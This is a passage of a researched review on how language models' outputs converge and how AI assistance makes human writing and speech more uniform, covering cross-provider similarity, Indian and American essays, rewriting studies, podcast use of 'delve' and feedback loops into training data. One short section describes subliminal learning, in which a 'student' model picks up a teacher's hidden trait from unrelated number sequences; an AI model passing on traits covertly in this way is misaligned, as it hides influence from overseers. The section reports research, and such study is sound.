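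Newer models don't seem to give more varied answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models were asked for uses of an object, the average distance between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

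Length may partly explain the larger decline. Patel and colleagues turned each model's complete list of uses into one vector and did not control for list length. In Wenger and Kenett's study, a prompt that produced wordier answers also produced smaller distances. The decline on real requests is small, but it did not depend on which model represented each company.

### Why the models resemble each other

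Companies build their models in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text, the shared goal of predicting the next token, and similar methods of later training. The census experiments support the explanation based on overlapping text, since shared data caused shared mistakes even in very simple models. The metaphor experiments fit it too, because the rivers and thieves that base models favoured are stock images that any large collection of English text would contain.

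Models also learn from each other's output, which is probably how the lighthouse stories spread. This can happen without anyone intending it. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) warns that text from one company's model ends up online, where other companies collect it for training.

A model may even pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. Researchers have found this effect in versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

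As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a tuning method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If that is right, hidden transmission may matter little when companies train models in other ways. Ordinary copying of names, images and phrases doesn't depend on LoRA.

Similar rating practices could also push models towards the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people judged each answer or pair of answers, giving 31,250 judgments in total. Scores from reward models and from language models used as judges matched average human ratings less well when answers were about equally good, or when people disagreed about them. If several companies' reward models score the same one of two equally good answers higher, their chatbots will converge on that answer.

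This is still a guess, because the study didn't test whether the reward models' unjustified preferences agree. Part of the mismatch would also be expected even with a good reward model. When answers are similar in quality, their average human ratings differ little, so chance differences between raters have more influence and lower the correlation.

Models may agree simply because they have all found the best answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a version of this explanation with multiple-choice questions, by counting how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. The models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. Shared right answers can't explain shared errors, although a tempting wrong option might. For open-ended requests, the explanation is also hard to square with Wenger and Kenett's results, where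 people's answers were about as original as the models' but much more varied.

Shared data and copying are the most likely main causes, since both can pass on a specific image or phrase. How much each contributes is unknown. *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't determine the causes, because the companies don't disclose enough about their training.

### Users who supply their own context

Most of these studies send every model the same short request, but real users often add details, so similar answers to these requests do not show that users end up with similar results. Someone who asks for a story about her grandmother's bakery in Lisbon, for example, is unlikely to get one about a lighthouse. *Artificial Hivemind* used requests from real users but kept only single messages of 15 to 200 characters, which excluded long instructions, pasted drafts and conversations in which a user rejects the first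 suggestion.

More detailed requests help somewhat. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that specific briefs and keywords made models' individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models still had much in common and leaned heavily towards digital technology. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests to ask for unexpected metaphors, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase could be due to chance. Neither study tested personal context, which varies between users.

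The context a user gives overrides the model's defaults only for the choices it covers. A woman who asks for a story about a bakery has chosen the setting, but if she doesn't name the baker's apprentice or decide how the story ends, the model will make those choices by default. These defaults can matter in aggregate even when any two users' results seem almost unrelated. Suppose the details users provide reduce the correlation between their results from 0.1 to 0.01. The standard deviation of the average across a million users would still be about a tenth of that of a single result, a hundred times what it would be if the results were independent.

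Context could therefore restore most of the variety that readers notice while the answers still lean the same way. To find out how much variety survives in practice, researchers have to compare the finished work of people who used a model with that of people who didn't.

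## Effects on what people write

Researchers can test whether people pass on a model's quirks by giving the model to some writers but not others and comparing the texts. If the assisted texts are more alike, the model's words may have replaced the writers' own, or the writers may have adopted its ideas and habits in text they wrote themselves. When people stop using the model, its words disappear from their writing, but the habits may remain. Outside experiments, writing may also have changed for unrelated reasons at the same time as chatbots became popular.

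### Stories that begin with a model's idea

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had help from GPT-4.

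The raters preferred the assisted stories. Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4% and of usefulness, which covered how publishable a story seemed, by 3.7%. Access to five ideas raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers with low scores on a creativity test gained the most, while those with the highest scores gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by turning each story into a vector, taking its cosine with the average of the other stories in its group, and multiplying by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unassisted stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so the effect was about a tenth of that range. This comparison is rough because the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Chance is unlikely to explain the increases, but it could explain the difference between the two assisted groups,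 so the study doesn't show that having a choice of ideas preserves variety.

The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to the model's idea than unassisted stories were to an idea on the same topic. This suggests that the assisted stories became more alike because their writers built on GPT-4's ideas. The vectors can't show how much of the effect came from borrowed plots and how much from copied wording.

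Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with the model but readers get a narrower range of stories. However, writers who had access to the model's ideas did not rate their own stories higher than other writers rated theirs. The dilemma could give them a reason to use the model more only if they learned that readers prefer the assisted stories. The researchers also state this condition in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*.

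Variety falls much further when a model writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did.

### Indian essays that read more like American ones

Many people now use a language model without asking it anything, because their email program or browser suggests how to finish a sentence. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested such a tool on 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. The participants wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever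 they paused, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

The model's defaults were Western. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. With the model's suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by a smaller amount.

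A similarity score between two groups is the same in both directions, so it can't show which group's writing moved towards the other's. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared Indians who had AI suggestions with Americans who didn't, and Americans who had them with Indians who didn't. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the first is nearly twice as large.

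The researchers also trained a program to guess the writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of unassisted texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". A request for leave need not mention any dish or festival, so the drop suggests that the AI assistance changed style as well as subject matter.

These results are less certain than the reported statistics imply. The test of similarity between the countries treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations, although they come from only 118 people and each text appears in dozens of pairs. The result for emails is based on just 65 assisted and 53 unassisted emails.

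The suggestions hardly affected which festival the Indian participants chose. Christmas was the favourite of 3 out of 24 without suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them. Three of the assisted Indians chose sushi as their favourite food and none of the unassisted ones did, but with groups this small, that could easily be chance. The details changed more clearly. In the researchers' examples, an unassisted writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while an assisted one wrote about family gatherings, happiness and warmth. Biryani was described without suggestions as cooked in the Malabar style with nutmeg, and with them as a dish with rich flavours and aromatic rice.

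Much of this effect came from the model's text replacing human text. Suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the assisted texts by Indian participants and 42% in those by American participants. The experiment didn't test whether participants kept writing this way after the suggestions stopped.

### The average effect and how much it varies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) also found homogenization when it pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies comparing people using generative AI with people working without it. The average effect was d = 0.334, according to the conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). The effect was statistically significant, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, did not explain it.

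The number d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.334 means that a random score from the AI users would be higher than a random score from the others about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Any one tool or task may have a much larger or smaller effect than the average. Within Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, d ranged from 0.26 among Indians to 0.44 between the two countries. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a separate meta-analysis, found that more than 80% of the variation in its results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. That figure concerns gains in creativity, but the loss of variety may depend just as much on the circumstances. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers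 have tried only a few combinations of tools, tasks and users.

In de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis, the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The difference may arise because a model's proposal for better buses is usable as it stands, so people have less reason to look for another. The analysis found no clear differences between open-ended exercises, writing and visual art.

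In a few of the studies, participants did a new task after they had stopped using the model, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had never used it. This is the most direct evidence that people themselves change, because the model was no longer supplying any text. But de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

### What a model removes when it edits

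People also ask models to polish text they have already written. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, covers more than 880,000 texts and combines rewriting tests with an analysis of trends over time. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

In the main rewriting test, the researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures. Four are measures of vocabulary, including the share of distinct words and the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. The variance of the scores shows how much the texts differ in complexity.

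The published variances give these changes for two of the instructions, "rephrase" and "use the best syntax and grammar":

| Model and instruction | Reddit stories | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −16% | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −24% | −18% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −31% | −22% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −25% | −21% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −51% | −29% |
| Llama 3 70B, grammar | −24% | +23% |

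The paper summarizes the significant falls in variance as 21% to 50%, which is slightly narrower than the range in the table and leaves out the one increase. These percentages also look larger than the changes on the original scale, because variance uses squared differences. A 21% fall in variance is an 11% fall in standard deviation, and a 50% fall is a 29% fall.

The rewritten texts mostly kept their content. When the researchers compared each text with its rewritten version, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also checked 20 pairs of stories and rated their similarity in meaning at 2.97 out of 3 on average. But a text can lose details while keeping its overall meaning. One sample story describes leather bindings that hold the narrator's wrists and ankles to a wooden chair. When told to be concise, GPT-3.5 mentioned only straps and a chair.

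These tests measure what happens when a model's wording replaces a person's. They probably overstate the effect of ordinary editing, since every text went through a model and nobody could reject a change. The models are also old, and newer ones may edit differently.

It is also uncertain how much variety a whole community loses when only some of its members use a model. If a is the share of texts that a model has edited, the variance of all the texts together is:

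V = (1 − a)V₀ + aV₁ + a(1 − a)D²

V₀ is the variance of the unedited texts, V₁ is the variance of the edited ones, and D is the difference between their averages. Suppose editing with a model halves the variance in complexity from 1 to 0.5 and raises average complexity by 1. If half the writers use the model, the total variance is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, the same as before anyone used it, because the difference between the averages offsets the greater uniformity of the edited texts. If everyone used the model, the variance would fall to 0.5.

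### Trends since ChatGPT's release

Sourati and colleagues looked for a fall in variety among texts that people had actually published. They collected 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch and 80,238 research abstracts, starting in January 2018. For each month, they calculated the variance of the complexity measures and fitted this equation:

variance = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × after + b₃ × time since release

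The term "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b₁ is the trend before the release, b₂ is the jump at the release, and b₃ is the change in the trend after it.

After ChatGPT's release, variety began to fall or fell faster in all three collections, though the change was barely significant for the news articles (p = 0.049). Variety in the abstracts had already been falling. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release, which is odd, because local reporters are unlikely to have adopted ChatGPT that quickly.

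A second analysis used a detection program to estimate how many of each month's texts a model had written. The researchers then used a Granger causality test to check whether earlier AI use and earlier variety together predict variety better than earlier variety alone. Including AI use improved the prediction for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the Reddit stories (p = 0.002), but not for the news articles (p = 0.114). The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 past months of both series, which meant estimating 41 numbers from 62 usable months.

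Despite its name, the test doesn't establish causes. A new forum rule or a change in who posts could have affected variety around the same time. For news, the study shows only that the changes coincided. For stories and abstracts, the timing is consistent with AI text replacing human text, which the rewriting tests show can reduce variety.

Words that models overuse have also become more common in non-English news. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists used it in 16. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

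Juzek then took the 20 most overused words in each language and compared how often they appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while the frequency of words that the model and journalists used equally often fell by 4.5%. The increase was 88.9% in Romanian, 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English. The overused words became less common in eight languages, including Persian, where their frequency fell by 33.2%.

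The change was statistically significant in every language, even where it went in the opposite direction from the one expected, because the samples are enormous. The overused words did better than the comparison words in 28 of the 34 languages, which is more informative than the significance tests. If either outcome were equally likely in each language and the languages were independent, a count of 28 or more would happen about once in 10,000 tries. But the languages aren't fully independent, since their newspapers cover many of the same events, and the pandemic dominated the news in the earlier period.

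The mix of news sites in the collection also changes from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for this because the data doesn't record where each sentence came from. Data for ten languages going back to 2012 strengthens the case that AI played a part. The use of words for emphasis, importance and care was fairly stable or rose slowly until 2021, and rose much faster after 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. Even if AI did cause it, the counts, like those for medical abstracts, can't separate pasted text from a change in journalists' own vocabulary. They also don't show that the languages are becoming more alike overall.

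A more direct way to measure replacement is to look for AI text itself. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, used a detection program on 490,000 English web pages from 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Before ChatGPT, the program flagged about 1% of pages, probably in error. In the first half of 2026, the rate was about 9% for .com addresses, 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov.

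The rate was higher, at 35%, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, because older pages can't contain much AI text. However, Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date, and that these aren't a random sample of the web. A second detector from the same company agreed with the first on 96% of pages, so the result depends little on which detector is used.

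The study shows that AI text makes up a growing share of the web, but some of it may be on pages that nobody would otherwise have written, so it hasn't necessarily replaced human text. The study doesn't measure how similar the pages are to one another, but it does count some familiar quirks. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, a group of words that models use especially often, including "delve" and "testament", more than doubled in frequency, as did sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". Em dashes became about twice as common.

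The size of these increases depends heavily on the starting point. The counts include only pages published after November 2022, so the figures for early 2023 probably come from relatively few pages. The favoured words rose by only 21% from the second half of 2023, and the "not just X" sentences by 26%, while em dashes still more than doubled.

### Benefits and costs for writers

Speed is the best-documented benefit for people writing in a second language. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indian participants, most of whom were not native English speakers, averaged 180 seconds per text with AI suggestions and 278 without them. Americans averaged 161 seconds with suggestions and 232 without. The Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions but gained less speed from each one, perhaps because the suggestions suited them less well.

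The suggestions also widened the vocabulary of the Indian texts. Indians writing unassisted repeated words more than Americans did, but this difference disappeared with suggestions. An individual text could therefore use more varied language even as the texts as a group became more alike. Grammatical errors decreased only slightly, and among the Indians the decrease could have been due to chance, so corrected grammar probably isn't the main reason their writing moved towards American English.

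AI help may also make prose clearer, but nobody in this experiment rated the texts for clarity. The closest evidence comes from Doshi and Hauser's less creative writers, whose stories were rated up to 26.6% better written with AI help. Kobak and colleagues' estimates show far more signs of AI use in computational papers from China than in papers from the United Kingdom, which suggests that many scientists find the help worthwhile. A researcher who would otherwise struggle to publish in English may care much more about a readable abstract than about sounding different from others.

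Better ideas may also be worth some loss of variety. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions, while people working with AI proposed more feasible and valuable ones. For someone who needs a single workable solution, feasibility and value probably matter more than novelty.

One drawback of AI editing is that the text reveals less about its author. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer traits such as personality, age group and political party from people's original texts, then tested them on AI-rewritten versions. The programs' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, fell by about 0.06 on average. The score for gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623, compared with 0.495 for guessing. The score for age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 for guessing.

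Some of that information may still be in the texts. The programs were trained only on unedited writing and might do better if trained on rewritten texts. The loss of particular clues was also small. The link between extraversion and pronoun use was no longer significant after rewriting, but the correlation had fallen only from 0.064 to 0.055. The correlation between neuroticism and words for negative emotions was stronger, at 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

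Rewriting also biased the programs' mistakes. After a text was rewritten, they more often guessed that its writer was older, male or a Democrat, including when the writer was a Republican. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker clues could protect people from surveillance or discrimination. But an employer who used such a program to screen applicants could misjudge those who had a model edit their letters.

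## Effects on speech, and the return of machine text to training data

Counting the words that a language model overuses in people's writing can't show whether they learned those words or pasted them from the model. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers can't paste text into a conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined podcasts for such words. Its July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours from 824,634 English-language episodes.

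The researchers started with 1.4 million episodes. Software kept only those with at least two speakers and four changes of speaker in a ten-minute stretch. A classifier then rated how spontaneous these sounded. The researchers had trained it on 399 episodes that three people rated by listening for hesitations, repetitions and filler words, and it was right about 90% of the time.

"Delve" ranked first when the researchers looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They had three early GPT models edit scientific abstracts, then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after.

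### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

The use of a word can drift for years, so a simple comparison of its frequency before and after ChatGPT's release could be misleading. Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, a stand-in built from other words that shows roughly how the word would have developed without ChatGPT:

expected y(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + …, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

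Here y is the logarithm of the share of episodes in month t that contain a given word. Software chooses the weights so that the mixture follows "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before the release. The estimated effect is the gap between "delve" and the mixture in the months after the release, with the weights unchanged.

Suppose the frequency of "delve" had always been halfway between those of "harbour" and "violin" on a logarithmic scale. If those words now appear in 10 and 40 of every 1,000 episodes, "delve" should appear in 20. If it appears in 29, its use is 45% higher than expected.

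The method fails if ChatGPT also changed the use of the comparison words. People who say "delve" may say "explore" less, for example, so the researchers excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the target word. They also kept only words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses by much, and chose the 100 whose earlier use was most similar to the target word's.

The use of "delve" rose well above its expected level and then fell below it:

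| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 44% rise runs from 22% to 63%. As a check, the researchers treated each of the 100 comparison words as if it were "delve". None departed as far from its synthetic control as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 comparisons. The evidence is weaker for business (p = 0.04) and education (p = 0.06), and in sports podcasts "delve" was 7% below its expected level.

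The 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, out of 3,535, also tended to become more common in science and technology podcasts. Use of 28 words increased relative to their synthetic controls (13 clearly), while use of 8 decreased (2 clearly). "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected, but "underscore" declined.

The researchers put the median peak for these words at about 50% above the expected level. That figure overstates the typical effect because it uses each word's highest point. On average, the words' growth sped up by 0.030 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 7% a year, which adds up to 11% over 18 months.

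An increase of this size in a few dozen words hardly changes how a conversation sounds. The study didn't measure how varied people's speech was, so the increase alone doesn't show homogenization. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

### Other explanations for the rise

The words may already have been growing more common before ChatGPT came out. To test this, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then. The average change in growth was close to zero (0.0004), compared with 0.033 for the real release date, November 2022. The change was highest, at 0.042, for September 2023, probably because people took up the words gradually, but this means the timing alone doesn't single out November 2022.

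As with medical abstracts, a change of subject is an unlikely explanation here, because "delve" and "meticulous" don't belong to any topic. A count of "swift" could include podcasters' mentions of Taylor Swift, so the researchers had a language model check the meaning of each occurrence and discard references to the singer.

Scripted speech is harder to rule out. The classifier was given only 12.5 minutes from the middle of each episode, while the word counts seem to cover whole episodes, which last 54 minutes on average. It could therefore miss a host who opens by reading an introduction that ChatGPT wrote and then talks freely, and "delve" is the sort of word that would appear in such an introduction.

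Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, though such talks are even more likely to be scripted. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, by Geng, Chen and colleagues, found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both the abstracts and the talks of machine learning conferences.

Even if all the speech was spontaneous, the podcasts don't show where the speakers got the words. Some may never have used ChatGPT and could have picked up "delve" from an article or a colleague. Zhivar Sourati, who led the study of AI rewriting, told USC Dornsife that people who don't use language models may feel pressure to talk like those around them who do.

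### Learning a chatbot's words in a game

An experiment with 496 people provides more direct evidence that speakers copy a chatbot. Yakura and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Each participant saw sets of six pictures, identified the one a chatbot described, and then described that picture aloud. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup" or "fix" rather than "repair". The choice of word was random, so neither a participant's existing habits nor a general trend can explain the results.

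During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When asked to choose between the two words directly, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

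The adoption therefore lasted at least three minutes, the longest period the experiment tested. The researchers call this entrenchment, which is a strong word for an effect measured within one session. Participants also gave the later descriptions for an imagined future player of the same game, so it made sense to reuse words that had worked. The effect was much smaller when participants chose directly between two words, a test that avoids some of this problem.

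Studies of conversations between people have found effects of about the same size, so a chatbot may influence a person's vocabulary no more than another person would. But a chatbot can spread the same word to millions of people, whereas different friends would pass on different words.

### Thirty days without ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer. They had 61 university students do two creative tasks a day for a week, one listing unusual uses for an object and the other improving a product. All the students worked alone on the first and last days. In the five days between, 31 of them used ChatGPT. Thirty days after the experiment, both groups listed uses for a sponge without help.

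ChatGPT improved the students' work while they had it, but on the seventh day their ideas were no longer clearly more creative than the other group's. The similarity between students' lists of uses followed a different pattern:

| Day | ChatGPT group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2–6, ChatGPT group assisted | 0.45–0.59 | 0.30–0.48 |
| 7, without ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.33 |
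| 30-day follow-up, without ChatGPT | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the homogenization persisted. The difference at the follow-up was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001), but if the test treated pairs of students as independent, as the test in the study of Indian and American writers did, the result is far less certain than the p-value implies.

The gap was also larger weeks after students stopped using ChatGPT (0.06) than it was the next day (0.03), which is odd because a learned habit should fade. The groups may have reacted differently to the sponge, or some students may have kept using ChatGPT at home. The former ChatGPT users also named more categories of uses (5.39 on average, compared with 4.27), and longer lists can score as more similar regardless of what they contain.

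The blogger birolbaskan reports in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* that the study went viral with a warning of permanent harm to people who had recently used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming. One follow-up test, which used a sponge, isn't enough to show permanent harm. De Rooij and Biskjaer, whose meta-analysis also found signs of persistence, treat the question as open.

### How machine text returns to training data

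Text from one model can end up in another's training data, as probably happened with the lighthouse stories. A model's words can also get there through people who pick them up, because developers may collect what those people publish. The next generation of models learns from both kinds of text and can pass the same words to its own users.

The loop can break at several points. Users may edit a phrase out before they publish, developers may filter the page out of their data, and later training may replace the habit. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the Hakka language of southern China and Taiwan, also treats the feedback as conditional. If models handle a minority language badly, its speakers may switch to a bigger one, leaving developers less new human text in it to train on. But AI could help people write more in the language without making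 their writing much more uniform. Evidence that a model is losing variety doesn't show that a community's speech is becoming more uniform.

### Three ways the loop could develop

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study the loop mathematically. They describe the style of each author, and of the language model, as a set of probabilities for features such as words and sentence patterns. Each author's style changes in steps:

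next style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

The number α measures how quickly the author adapts, and λ measures how far the author conforms to the model. The author ends up with their own preferred style if λ is 0 and with the model's if λ is 1.

In the first scenario, everyone uses the same model and it never changes. In the second, the developer keeps retraining the shared model on what the authors write:

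next model = β × current model + (1 − β) × average of the authors' new styles

In the third scenario, each author has a personal model. It learns from a mixture in which the author's own style has weight ρ and the average style has weight 1 − ρ.

Suppose Ana would naturally choose "delve" over "explore" 10% of the time, Ben would do so 50% of the time, and the model starts at 90%. With λ at 0.5 for both and ρ at two thirds, they end up here:

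| Scenario | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Shared model, never retrained | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Shared model, retrained on both authors | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Personal models | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

A shared model halves the difference between Ana and Ben whether or not the developer retrains it. In general, if all authors conform equally, a shared model multiplies the differences between them by 1 − λ, while personal models multiply them by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), a larger factor. With a shared model, the differences vanish only if everyone conforms completely or wanted the same style to begin with. Otherwise, variety falls for a while and then settles at a lower level.

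Retraining changes where the two authors end up. The model starts at 90% and settles at 30%, the average of the authors' own preferences. On these assumptions, the loop removes a quirk instead of amplifying it, because the model keeps learning from people whose tastes never change.

Neither assumption is safe in real life. The synonym game suggests that people's preferences can shift towards a chatbot's, at least briefly. Developers also put each new language model through instruction and preference training, which could restore the 90% every time. The second scenario leaves out both effects, so it probably understates how much quirks persist.

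In simulations with 100 imaginary authors and ten features of style, personal models preserved much more variety when they learned mostly from their own user. The average divergence between authors, which is 0 when all styles are the same, was 0.057 with ρ at 0 and 0.171 with ρ at 1. The retrained shared model left less variety than the fixed one, but this isn't a general result, because it arose partly from differences in how much the imaginary authors conformed and partly from how the measure works.

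Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose λ, how much they conform to the model's style. Conforming makes an author's writing easier to read but less personal, and authors also like to stand out from each other. Suppose the weights on readability, personal style and standing out are 3, 1 and 1, and no two authors depart from the model's style in the same direction. Each author would then choose a λ of two thirds, but the group would be better off if everyone chose one half. Variety, measured by squared distances between styles, would then be 2.25 times as high.

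Writers in the model conform too much because each ignores how their own distinctiveness helps the others stand out. As with the two firms that bought the same hiring algorithm, everyone ends up worse off even though nobody makes a mistake. But if writers don't care about standing out, conformity is just useful standardization. Nobody has estimated these weights, or λ, from real writers, so the model shows when variety would fall but not by how much.

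### Model collapse

An older worry was that training models on machine text would ruin them. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported what they called model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse and lose the rarer parts of the original data.

Suppose a character's name appears in one in 1,000 human stories, and each new model learns only from 1,000 stories by the previous model. The chance that the name is missing from the first batch is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it is missing, no later model can learn it, and more common names take its place.

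Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding machine text to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it. In the example, the original 1,000 stories would stay in every training set, so the name could never disappear. Real training data is probably closer to this case, because old books and web pages remain available. But the names a model uses most can still fill much of the new text.

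Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor, because people have begun to talk like the models. Judging by their own numbers, this seems to be a minor problem so far. "Delve" became 44% more common in the podcasts where its use rose most. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. Speech and abstracts are different kinds of language, but people who have picked up a little of ChatGPT's vocabulary clearly still talk much more like people did before than like the model.

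### Words that people avoid

The fall of "delve" shows that people's speech doesn't simply become more like the models' output. The word's use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, when it was becoming notorious as a sign of AI text. OpenAI also released GPT-4o to free users at about that time, and its newer models use the word less. In abstracts edited by the models, the odds ratio for "delve" fell from about 380 for GPT-3.5 to 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which uses the word less than the human authors did.

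Changes to the models probably don't explain the whole decline. GPT-4o still greatly overused "delve", so its users kept seeing the word. If people had only stopped learning it from ChatGPT, its use should have returned to the expected level. Instead, in the sample of all subjects, its use hardly rose and then fell to 35% below that level. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 7% to 57% below, but it suggests that some speakers stopped using a word they had never picked up from a chatbot, presumably to avoid sounding like one.

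The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi expects culture to resist uniformity more broadly. In *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, Liu Xia (刘霞, 2026) summarizes his argument that globalization has reduced some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, but that new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. The report attributes this resilience to a desire to be distinctive, which grows stronger when people fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. In Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), AI enthusiasts make the related point that every new technology has raised fears of cultural decline.

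Acerbi's history is a good reason to doubt that everyone will end up writing alike, but it is less reassuring about what disappears, since a new online subculture doesn't replace a lost language. If everyone avoids the words associated with chatbots, those words become rarer in human language. Yakura and colleagues warn that people who learned formal English with a chatbot's help may also face suspicion for using them.

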